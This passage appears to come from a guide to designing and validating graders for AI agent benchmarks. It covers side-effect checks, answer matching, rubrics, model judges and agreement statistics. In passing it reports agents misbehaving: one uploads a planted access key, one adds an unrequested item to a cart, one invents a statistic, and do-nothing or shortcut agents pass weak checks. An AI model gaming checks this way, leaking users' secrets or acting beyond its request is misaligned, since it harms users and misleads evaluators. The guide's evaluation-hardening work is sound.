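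A correct check that depends on a live website can break when the site changes. Zhu and colleagues found that redesigned sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, because the scripts looked for page elements that had moved or been renamed. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. The 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit, reached only if the agent would otherwise have passed all of them.

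### OSWorld 2

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) addresses the last problem by running its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. Each copy stores its data in a structured file, which the grader reads at the end along with anything the agent uploaded. The benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A single yes-or-no check would reveal little about such a long job, so the tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. The grader applies these to the end state and ignores the order in which the agent reached them.

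One task gives the agent a 19-second clip from a video game and asks it to cover every spider with black pixels, because the user is afraid of spiders. The agent has to keep the clip the same length and leave the rest of the picture untouched. The grader samples moments from the finished video and checks whether black boxes cover the spiders. It also deducts points for covering too much of the background, because an entirely black video would cover every spider too. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.69 on this task. At one point it put the box on the wrong side of the picture, and at another the box covered about 30% of the frame.

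The developers looked for false passes and false fails by having people solve the tasks, having coding agents write tests that try to cheat, and reading the transcripts of trial runs. In one of their examples, the user asks for the shortest walking route, and a grader that checks only the places along the way will also accept a driving route. They also found a false fail in a visa application task, where an agent did the work but lost points because of how the grader converted equivalent values to a standard form.

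More such faults may remain. GPT-5.5 labelled the transcripts of four models, and people checked its labels. It flagged a plausible mismatch between the intended and recorded results in 31% to 43% of runs, though this label also covers expired logins and environments that reset themselves, as well as grading errors.

Correcting a task creates a new problem, because later agents no longer attempt the same task as earlier ones. OSWorld 2 never edits a published release. It issues a new one that records the exact versions of the tasks, websites and code, and it advises against comparing scores across releases.

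### Checking that nothing else changed

According to Zhu and colleagues, WebArena and the original OSWorld inspect only the records that the task was meant to change, so an agent can do extra damage, such as cancelling an order the customer wanted to keep, and still pass.

AppWorld was designed with this danger in mind. It simulates nine everyday apps, such as shopping, email and payments, with about 100 fictional users. *ProST* (2025) explains that a person writes several assertions, or statements about the final database, for each of AppWorld's 750 tasks, and that all of them must be true for the agent to pass. Some assertions confirm the requested change, and others rule out changes that nobody asked for. For example, one task in AppWorld-UL, the variant with missing details described earlier, is to return a Nike shirt. One assertion could require a return request for the shirt and another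 could rule out any other new returns, without restricting how the agent finds the order.

The weakness is that someone has to anticipate the unwanted changes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests whether verifiers catch one that is easy to overlook, a correct action done twice. An assertion such as "a payment to the landlord exists" is still true if the agent has paid the rent twice. The researchers took correct runs, added a second copy of an action that changes the database, replayed the runs from a fresh start and recorded the verifiers' verdicts.

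To check that the repeated action had changed something, the researchers used AppWorld's change counters, which go up whenever an action adds, updates or removes a row in a table. If the altered run passes although its counters are higher than those of the correct run, the grader has missed a side effect. The researchers left 33 passes unconfirmed because the repeated action had added nothing to the count. Comparing counters is an easy safeguard for any task author, but it can't replace comparing the values, since a $50 payment and a $500 payment add the same number of rows.

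OSWorld 2 runs eight general side-effect checks on some of its tasks, looking for problems such as damaged documents, a full disk, leaked passwords and keys, and weakened security settings. In one task, the agent has to finish a healthcare programming project and upload the code to GitLab, a site for sharing code. The developers had planted a fake access key in one of the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the key and uploaded the file anyway. It received a full score of 1.0, although the side-effect check reported the leak.

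The benchmark reports such findings separately from the score, so readers can see both how capable and how careful an agent is. But anyone who looks only at the score will count this run as a success, even though it left the user's key in a shared repository, which most users would object to. The success criterion should account for any side effect that would make the customer reject the work.

### Making success hard to reach by accident

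Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that it can't be refunded and turns the customer down, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Many of these tasks also don't require the agent's messages to contain any particular text.

Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that stops immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

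The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%. So requiring an unchanged database does catch agents that give in to the customer or change something by mistake. But an agent that never started passes the same check as one that refused for the right reason.

The obvious repair is to require evidence that the agent found the reason and stated it. For the non-refundable ticket, the grader could require all of the following:

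- The database is unchanged.
- The agent retrieved the ticket's fare conditions, by whatever route.
- The agent told the customer that it would not refund the ticket because the fare is non-refundable.

*APPSim-Bench* (2026) has a similar category of tasks, in which the agent passes only if both the end state and its answer are correct. τ³-bench tasks have a field for plain-language statements about the agent's conduct, which *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) treats as the expected behaviour. Somebody still has to judge whether the agent's message meets such a requirement, which is difficult. For example, a check that searches for "non-refundable" would also pass "your ticket is non-refundable, but I've made an exception".

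Another option is to give the agent somewhere to record its decision. If the airline's software requires the agent to close each case with a reason, the correct end state differs from the starting state, and a program can check it. But if there are only five reasons to choose from, an agent that picks one at random will be right 20% of the time. A second task with a refundable ticket helps, because an agent that refuses everyone will fail it.

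### Matching short answers

Some tasks require the agent to report a fact, such as the price of a product or the length of a journey, and the grader compares the reply with an answer key. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes three ways WebArena does this. Exact matching requires the reply to be identical to the key. Substring matching requires the key to appear somewhere in the reply. In the third method, a language model decides whether the reply and the key mean the same thing. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 WebArena tasks that use substring matching and 45 that use exact matching.

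A program can also normalise the reply and the answer key, converting both to a standard form before comparing them. *TimeWarp* (2026), another browser benchmark, converts "57.7 million", "13th" and "thirteen" to numbers. The reply's number must then equal the key's unless the task allows a margin.

To see how the methods differ, suppose the agent in the invented flight task must answer with only the total price of the cheapest seat. The correct answer is $385.

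| Reply | Correct? | Exact match with "385" | Contains "385" | Normalised to a single amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $385.00 | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| three hundred and eighty-five dollars | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| not $385 | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $310, $385, $412 or $450 | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| $1,385 | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact matching rejects equivalent wording. Substring matching accepts more correct replies, but it also accepts replies that deny the answer or list every candidate. Requiring the key to be a separate word, as TimeWarp does for text, prevents "10" from matching "100". It may not prevent "1" from matching "$1,385", because a simple program treats the comma as the end of a word.

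Normalising gives the right verdict on all six replies, partly because the instruction asked for only the amount. If the agent could answer in a full sentence, the program would have to find the right number among the others and detect any "not". It's much easier to give the agent a separate field for its final answer. The task author also has to decide how precise a number should be, to avoid repeating the mistake of the CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12.

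Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults of this kind make WebArena overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Its substring matching checks only whether the reply contains the expected text, so an agent can pass by reciting the contents of a page. For tasks with no valid answer, the model judge accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing can pass here too. The judge also accepted a wrong answer that a program comparing the numbers would have rejected. Asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport, an agent answered 45 minutes and 8 minutes, but the expected answer was 63 minutes.

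WebArena also rejects some correct runs. Dong and colleagues examined 23 failed runs and found that 5 had been wrongly rejected. In one of them, the agent had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. The sample is small, and these errors don't simply cancel out the false passes, since they may affect agents that write in long sentences differently from those that give bare values.

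Anyone who corrects such verdicts by hand needs a rule for what counts as evidence. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably met the task's requirements. They relied first on the site's records, then on screenshots, and never let the agent's notes about what it had done override either.

Finally, a short answer has to be hard to guess. A few τ-bench tasks require only trivial text, such as "4". Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that outputs all the data it can find, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, slightly more than the agent that did nothing.

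### The state checks for the refund task

In the invented refund task, order 1187 has two $48 charges, A and B. The agent has to refund either one and email the customer an apology with the amount and the date. Suppose the shop's software allows one refund per charge.

The manager could make a reference solution by refunding charge A, save the resulting database and compare the database from every run with it. This would wrongly fail every agent that refunded charge B. If capable agents chose between the charges at random, half of their correct refunds would fail. Saving a second database for charge B would fix this, but a task with three such customers would need 2³ = 8 databases. The saved database would also contain the email from the reference solution, and no agent would write exactly the same one.

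It's better to check the conditions directly:

```
before  = the shop's data at the start of the run
after   = the shop's data when the agent stops
refunds = all refunds in "after" that are not in "before"
emails  = all sent emails in "after" that are not in "before"
```

PASS only if all of these are true:
  1. refunds contains exactly one refund, R
  2. R is for charge A or charge B
  3. the amount of R is $48.00
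  4. R goes to the card that paid for order 1187
  5. the payment system has accepted R
  6. emails contains at least one email
  7. every email in emails goes to the customer and nobody else
  8. all other records are the same in "before" and "after",
     ignoring logs, timestamps and the status of R's charge
Otherwise FAIL
```

An agent that does nothing fails line 1, and so does one that refunds both charges. Line 4 rejects store credit. Line 6 accepts more than one email because the instruction doesn't set a limit, and an agent that notices a typo should be free to send a correction. An agent that refunds the right amount, writes to the customer and then cancels the order passes every line except the last.

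Line 8 needs the most care. The shop's software writes to its logs and updates timestamps whenever anyone uses it, and it changes the status of a charge after a refund. A comparison that included these changes would fail every run. The manager can find them by refunding each charge in a fresh copy of the shop and listing everything that differs afterwards. Notes that staff add to an order should count as logs, since a conscientious agent may well leave one. But the exceptions have to name specific fields. If the grader ignored the whole payments table, it would miss a change to another customer's payment.

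These checks confirm that the customer will get the right amount and that the agent sent an email, but they don't cover what the email says. An email saying "we are unable to refund your $48" would also pass a search for "48", so the apology, the amount and the date need a grader that can judge the text.

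## Grading open-ended work with rubrics and model judges

A simple program can't judge whether the refund email is an apology, since a search for "sorry" would pass "sorry, we can't help you" and fail "we apologise". Reports are harder, because two good reports on the same company may share hardly a sentence. Even checking a number in a spreadsheet is difficult, because the program must be told which cell to check, and agents lay out their sheets differently.

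When an agent does a long task on a live website, such as shopping, the tester can't inspect the site's database. The only evidence is the transcript, which may contain dozens of screenshots.

In such cases the grader has to be a person or a model judge. Asking either whether the agent did a good job produces a verdict that is hard to repeat or dispute. A rubric replaces that question with a list of written criteria, and the grader answers yes or no to each.

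### Splitting the job into criteria

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade 90 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip. Each rubric has 5 to 13 criteria, each written as a short true-or-false statement. Slightly more than half of the criteria concern safety, such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email.

In one task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email reveals that somebody has hired it for the evening. The agent also has to name the files that support its conclusions about budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs met all nine criteria, which ShellBench requires for a pass. Another 518 failed only because the agent didn't name the required files. The request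 did ask for them, so the criterion is fair, but the 26% pass rate would badly mislead a tester who wanted to know whether agents can choose a restaurant. Grading each criterion separately makes the cause of the low pass rate easy to see.

A criterion is only useful if different judges would apply it in the same way. In *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial work, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reject criteria such as "the analysis is deep and thorough" because they give the judge nothing to check. They accept a criterion that awards one point for each of four named measures of an investment's risk and return. They want criteria that two judges would score the same way at least 90% of the time, that an agent can't satisfy with empty phrases, and that don't reward the same merit twice. They also warn against splitting a rubric too finely. Their own rubrics have 38 to 49 items, but reducing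 every criterion to a single fact could produce more than 1,000 for one complex task.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a judge can't apply a criterion missing from the rubric. Some missing criteria are professional habits that nobody writes down. Brokerage analysts, for instance, always include a risk section in their reports, even when the request doesn't mention it. The FinProBench team looks for such habits in at least 20 real documents per occupation and keeps those that appear in 60% or more. This is a good way to find candidate criteria, but a common habit isn't necessarily a requirement. Before adding one to a rubric, the task's author should ask a practitioner if they would send back work that lacked it.

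### How the Universal Verifier writes and applies a rubric

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, released in April 2026, uses AI models to grade agents that carry out errands in a web browser. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe improving it over 32 experiments and attribute roughly half of the improvement to better rubrics.

In early versions, a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single step. With access to the run, it tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. Now a model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, and the run is scored in a separate step afterward.

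Models also invent rubric requirements. One instruction was to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticket site Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric awarded points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned five of nine points and failed. Under the new rubric, which contains only what the task needs, the same run earned five of six points and passed.

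Another fault in rubrics is penalizing one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points for choosing the wrong singer but not for the search that followed, because it scores each criterion on whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that point. The final answer is still wrong, which is one reason the verifier also judges the result separately.

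Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. In another task, the agent has to report the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or say that no flights are available. The rubric marks the price criterion as conditional, and the verifier drops it if the screenshots show that there was no such flight.

To score the run, a model first rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier examines the most relevant ones for each. The verifier scores the rubric twice, first using only the record of what the agent wrote and did, then with the screenshots. Differences between the two scores can expose invented claims. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on earlier results by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. This process takes a lot of computation, with about 65 calls to AI models for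 a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

No rubric can list every way an agent can go wrong, so the verifier also searches separately for side effects. It caught one agent that was told only to compare delivery options for a car part but added the part to the shopping cart.

### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task:

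process score = points earned on applicable criteria / maximum points on applicable criteria

In the AirAsia task, the agent earned 2 out of 2 points for running the search, 7 out of 7 for establishing whether there were direct flights, and 1 out of 4 for reporting the seat price. Its process score was 10/13, or about 0.77. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would have been excluded from both the points earned and the points possible, and the same work on the other two criteria would have scored 9/9.

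The process score penalises the agent for choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after a single attempt, but not for failures outside the agent's control, such as a login page it has no password for, a sold-out product or a restaurant with no free tables.

The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Some typical cases show how the two compare:

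| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | Success | Success |
| A login page stopped the agent, which reported it clearly | Success | Failure |
| The agent bought the wrong product | Loses points | Failure |
| The agent added an extra item to the cart | Loses points | Failure |

For most tasks, the outcome should decide whether the agent succeeded, because a user who wanted a train ticket isn't helped by a careful search that fails to get one. The process score is more useful for finding out what went wrong. A high process score with a failed outcome suggests that even a capable agent could not have finished the task. The task's author should then repair the environment or remove the task, unless the test is meant to measure how agents cope with such obstacles.

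People can disagree about what a "reasonable user" would accept. Rosset and colleagues assume that this person doesn't mind if the agent rounds $5.95 to $6, but would object to an unrequested warranty. They also assume that someone who wants a table at a restaurant is flexible about the booking site unless they say otherwise. A task author who disagrees should put the exception in both the instruction and the rubric, so that the judge doesn't have to infer it.

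### Measuring agreement with Cohen's κ

The usual way to test a model judge is to have people grade the same work and count how often the judge agrees with them. The raw percentage can overstate the judge's accuracy. If nearly every run is a failure, two judges who reject almost everything will usually agree, even if neither has looked at the work.

Cohen's κ (kappa), which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

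κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and a model each grade 100 runs, that each passes 70, and that they agree on 80. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and

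κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

If each had passed 85 runs instead, the same 80 agreements would give a κ of only about 0.22.

κ doesn't show in which direction the judge errs, so testers need the error rates as well. Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge, which show a model the screenshots from a run but don't use a rubric. In the table, false passes are a share of the runs that people judged to be failures, and false fails are a share of those that people judged to be successes. The model behind each verifier is in brackets.

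| Verifier | κ, 140 runs | False passes | False fails | κ, 106 runs | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

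The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the test is for. Its advantage over older verifiers comes only partly from its newer model, GPT-5.2. Giving the older verifiers the same model reduced their false passes but made them reject more successful runs.

On the 106 runs, two human annotators working without help had a κ of 0.57 with each other, while the verifier had a κ of 0.39 against their verdicts. Raw agreement was closer, at 80% between the annotators and about 79% with the verifier. The κ values differ so much because the verifier rejected most runs, which made chance agreement more likely. The paper says the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the researchers calculated the verifier's reported κ of 0.58 from verdicts that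 the annotators gave after reading its reasoning.

The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on outcomes after reading the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had accepted an agent's pick for the cheapest certified used Porsche, then changed the verdict because the verifier had found a cheaper one in the same search results. But people can also abandon a correct verdict after reading a confident explanation, so 0.39 is probably too low and 0.58 too high.

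The results on the 140 runs are probably somewhat inflated too, because the researchers used those runs to develop the verifier. All 246 runs also came from one small agent, Fara-7B. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be assumed to hold for another. A tester who compares several agents should therefore have people check a sample of runs from each.

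People found the process harder to judge than the outcome. The two annotators used the same rubric, but their agreement on whether the process was successful was only κ = 0.45.

### How well model judges apply a rubric

A verdict on a whole run can be wrong because the rubric is wrong or because the judge misapplies it. Two studies from 2026 isolate the judge's errors by giving it fixed criteria and comparing each of its answers with a human's.

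*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking tasks, in which an agent may have to produce a spreadsheet and a slide deck that agree with each other. Its dataset, BankerVerifierBench, contains 24 tasks, with one agent's work on each, from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, 2,464 in total. Two practising bankers independently judged every criterion. They agreed on 92.1% (κ = 0.82), and a senior reviewer settled the final answers.

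The agents had met 66.3% of the criteria. A lazy judge that answered "met" every time would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers report an F1 score for the unmet criteria. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's "unmet" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all the unmet criteria that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

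The lazy judge finds nothing and scores 0, while a perfect judge scores 1.

The researchers' grader, Gandalf, is an agent with access to the same kinds of tools as the agent it grades. For each criterion, it decides which files to open and which calculations to run. It works on a copy of the files, so it can't change the original work. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf correctly marked an average of 716 criteria as unmet, wrongly marked 111 met criteria as unmet, and missed 115 unmet ones. Its precision was 0.866 (716/827) and its recall was 0.862 (716/831), which gives an F1 of 0.864.

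Archipelago, a grader that reads the extracted contents of changed documents, came close with 0.852 but cost almost five times as much to run. Agent-as-a-Judge, which follows a fixed sequence of steps to inspect files, scored 0.702. On 396 criteria for personal errands, such as managing a calendar and contacting people, Gandalf scored 0.955 and Archipelago 0.842. One likely reason for the wider gap is that the documents don't always show what an agent did with its other tools, such as whether it sent a message.

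A tester doesn't necessarily need Gandalf. RewardKit, which another team developed at the same time, also lets an agent inspect the files. With GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit scored 0.884 and Gandalf 0.883, and RewardKit was cheaper with all four models tested. Giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions and special tools for looking up financial data didn't measurably improve its F1. The benefit seems to come mainly from letting the judge open the files and decide what to check, although the researchers didn't test that feature separately.

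Gandalf's error rate also depended on the type of criterion. It was wrong on about 5% of criteria that required checking a stated figure or confirming that a section existed. The error rate was 16% for criteria about visual presentation and 15% for those that required tracing a value between sheets or files. These two types were also difficult for the other graders. An author can make tracing a value easier by naming both places in the criterion, for example "the net debt on slide 4 equals the net debt in the valuation sheet".

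Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gandalf's F1 barely changed, at 0.849, but it accepted 92 fewer criteria that the agent hadn't met and rejected 155 more that the agent had met.

For the second study, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench from 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for the transcripts of coding agents. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels (κ = 0.81), and the researchers then resolved the rest.

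RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy instead of F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of met criteria the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 on coding transcripts, with 89.4%. The human groups' original labels, compared with the final ones, averaged 94.5% and 90.5% respectively. By this measure, the best models of spring 2026 were already about as reliable as trained annotators.

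However, the criteria were unusually clean. The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One, for example, required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date to judge it by. They had also removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. A judge would probably do worse on a rubric that nobody had checked this way.

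Peng and colleagues found two typical errors in the judges' explanations. Some accept partial evidence as complete, and others add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording. They also give a simplified example in which a judge answers a different but related question. An agent was instructed never to reveal passwords or keys, and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and explained the rule. The judge was supposed to check whether the agent had kept its instructions hidden, but passed it because it had protected the key.

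Before labelling began, the human annotators received rules that would also work well in a judge's instructions. The annotators had to accept paraphrases unless the criterion required exact wording, look for evidence in the whole transcript, and not count an agent's plan to do something as evidence that it had done it.

How the tester runs the judge matters too:

- Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer helps, but most of the gain comes from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.
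- Giving the judge four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's score on coding transcripts, often by more than ten points. The effect on reports was small and mixed. Gandalf, which looks up evidence as it needs it, did best with 16 criteria per session and no better with four.
- Telling the judge to be strict raised one weaker model's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered that of a stronger model by 9.2, so a tester has to try such wording on the model they plan to use.

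The three strongest models also tended to make different mistakes. On average, only 16% of their errors overlapped on reports and 21% on coding transcripts. A second model checking the first should therefore catch errors that repeated votes from one model would miss, although the study didn't test this.

A rubric's total score can look more reliable than the judgments on each criterion that produce it. *FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 100-point rubrics for financial work, with partial credit and tolerances for numbers. Across 120 pieces of work, its model judge's totals differed from a financial expert's by an average of 1.6 points and never by more than five. The totals are close, but a point wrongly given for one criterion can cancel a point wrongly withheld for another. The expert and the judge also used the same rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric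 left something out.

### Comparing whole pieces of work

Another way to grade open-ended work is to ask experts which of two pieces they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own real work. Other experts from the same occupation were given the request and reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one from a human professional and the rest from AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

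Even without labels, an expert could have guessed which pieces came from a model by recognising its habits. The researchers noticed that OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons. The researchers record each judgment as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert's judgment H and the automated grader's judgment A is

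agreement = 1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the comparisons. Opposite preferences count as 0, and a preference against a tie counts as one half. The researchers considered κ less suitable because it doesn't directly fit a scale with a middle value.

The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with each other (70.8%). The experts themselves were not especially consistent, since two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often about work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

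People agreed much more often about the bankers' criteria than about GDPval's whole deliverables. The two percentages are different measures of agreement, but it's plausible that people agree more easily on whether a deck includes a disclaimer than on which of two decks is better. But a rubric misses whatever its author didn't think to write down. A report can meet 40 criteria and still be tedious or incoherent, and a brilliant answer to a question nobody anticipated earns no points. An expert comparing two whole reports can take all of this into account.

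On the other hand, a preference doesn't establish that the job was done. The better of two tax returns may still contain an error that would lead to a fine, and a model's win rate depends on how good the human's work was. Comparisons also cost far more, and a ranking alone doesn't identify the fault that needs fixing, which is why GDPval's experts had to justify their choices. If a task has a success criterion, a rubric is a better way to judge whether the work met it. Expert comparisons are useful for checking the rubric, because if experts keep preferring work that failed, the rubric probably contains a bad criterion or lacks a good one.

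### Criteria for the refund email

In the invented refund task, the agent has to send an apology that tells the customer how much money they will get back and when. Suppose that the shop's policy promises refunds within five working days. The manager drafts four criteria for a model judge:

1. The email apologises for charging the customer twice.
2. The email tells the customer that they will get back $48.
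3. The email tells the customer when the money should arrive, and this agrees with the refund policy.
4. The email is professional and reassuring.

The first three criteria come directly from the instruction. "We noticed a duplicate charge and have refunded $48" fails the first because it contains no apology. "We have refunded the extra charge" fails the second because the customer has to work out the amount. "You will have your money soon" fails the third, while "within five working days" or the correct date would pass.

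The fourth is a bad criterion. One judge might find a three-sentence email refreshingly professional and another might find it cold. A model might also decide that a reassuring email has to offer a voucher or explain what went wrong, neither of which the manager requested. The manager therefore has to decide what sort of email would be unacceptable. If the worry is that the agent will make the double charge sound like the customer's mistake, the repaired criterion is:

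4. The email does not blame the customer for the double charge.

The instruction doesn't mention this, but any competent support worker would assume it.

The judge needs the refund policy and the text of every email the agent sent, but not the agent's closing message, which might describe the emails more favourably than they deserve. The manager should tell the judge to read the emails in order and let a later statement replace an earlier one. Otherwise, an agent that wrote "$84" and corrected it a minute later could fail the second criterion. The run succeeds only if the emails meet all four criteria and the shop's records pass their own checks.

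## Trying the task out before anyone is scored on it

An author who has written an instruction, an environment and a grader still doesn't know whether the three work together. The easiest way to find out is to submit work that clearly deserves to pass or fail and look for wrong verdicts. Five submissions should expose most of the common faults: a reference solution, an empty submission from a do-nothing agent, a correct solution that differs from the reference, a near miss, and a shortcut that satisfies the checks without doing the job. The two correct solutions should pass and the other three should fail. It makes sense to test these before paying for runs by real agents, because when a real agent fails, the author has to work out whether the agent or the task caused the failure.

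### Submissions with known verdicts

The first step is to write a reference solution that starts from the same instruction, files and tools as the agent. This is harder than it sounds for someone who already knows the answer. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose solution already contains the key. The grader will accept the decrypted text, but that doesn't show that anyone else could have decrypted it. He expects authors to be able to explain every step from the instruction to the accepted answer, in the detail normal for their field. He thinks authors who can't do this probably don't understand their own task. The risk is greatest when the grader checks exact values, because a single wrong sign in the author's calculation would make it reject every agent that gets the sign right.

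A reference solution also tests the environment if it carries out the steps the task asks for. Wang and colleagues describe a task that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with git, although the environment contains neither git nor the history. A reference solution that follows this instruction will fail at its first command and expose the fault. The fault will stay hidden if the solution only writes the finished answer to a file, because it will still pass.

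Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no time, and it would have immediately shown that τ-bench passes such an agent on 38% of its airline tasks. But if the do-nothing agent fails, that is only weak evidence that the grader works, because a grader that accepts any file with the right name will also fail an agent that produces no file.

Grading a correct solution that differs from the reference shows whether the grader depends too heavily on one answer. According to Bercovich, this dependence often arises when an author develops the solution and the grader together, and derives the checks from the answer instead of the instruction. It's especially easy to miss with invented data, because the grader may rely on an assumption the author made when generating the data, which nobody else could guess. An author who already has one solution may struggle to think of another, so it's better to ask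 a colleague who hasn't seen the reference to write it. Agents' runs can also provide different solutions. Bercovich turns the log of an agent's attempt into a script and steps through it to see what went wrong.

A near miss meets every condition but one. In the invented flight task, it could be a Friday seat from Boston to Denver that costs $412, which is over the price limit. The author should confirm that the grader rejects it, and that the price check is the reason. If the grader rejected the booking because the passenger's middle initial was missing, the price check may not work at all. Each near miss tests only one condition, so a success criterion with four conditions ideally needs four near misses.

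To devise a shortcut, the author has to imagine an agent that wants the verdict and doesn't care about the job.

### A shortcut that matched all eight answers

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026), from the AI model and data sharing platform Hugging Face, recommends that builders start from existing tasks and tools so they have more time for domain expertise and validation. It gives a good worked example, adapting a task from Terminal-Bench for a physics lab that wants an agent to analyse measurements of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

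When a laser shines on graphene, the spectrum of the scattered light has several peaks, and the ratio between two of them indicates how many defects the sample has. To measure the peaks properly, a physicist fits a curve to each one, which gives the peak's position, width and height. The guide's test set has eight tasks, each with a synthetic spectrum.

A trial in the guide used a script that skipped the fitting and just read off the heights of the peaks. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a summary of the guide for Korean developers, reports that the script's ratios matched the expected ones on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so a check on the fitted values of each peak was added, which stopped it from passing.

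Checking the fitted values is consistent with the advice to grade results and not methods, even though the script got the right ratio without fitting any peaks. The lab wanted an agent to fit peaks, and the fitted values are results that a grader can check whichever software produced them. If the lab had wanted only the ratio, a better repair would have been to add spectra on which reading the heights gives the wrong answer, for example because two peaks overlap. If no such spectrum ever turned up in the lab's work, the script would just be an easier way to do the job, and the grader should accept it.

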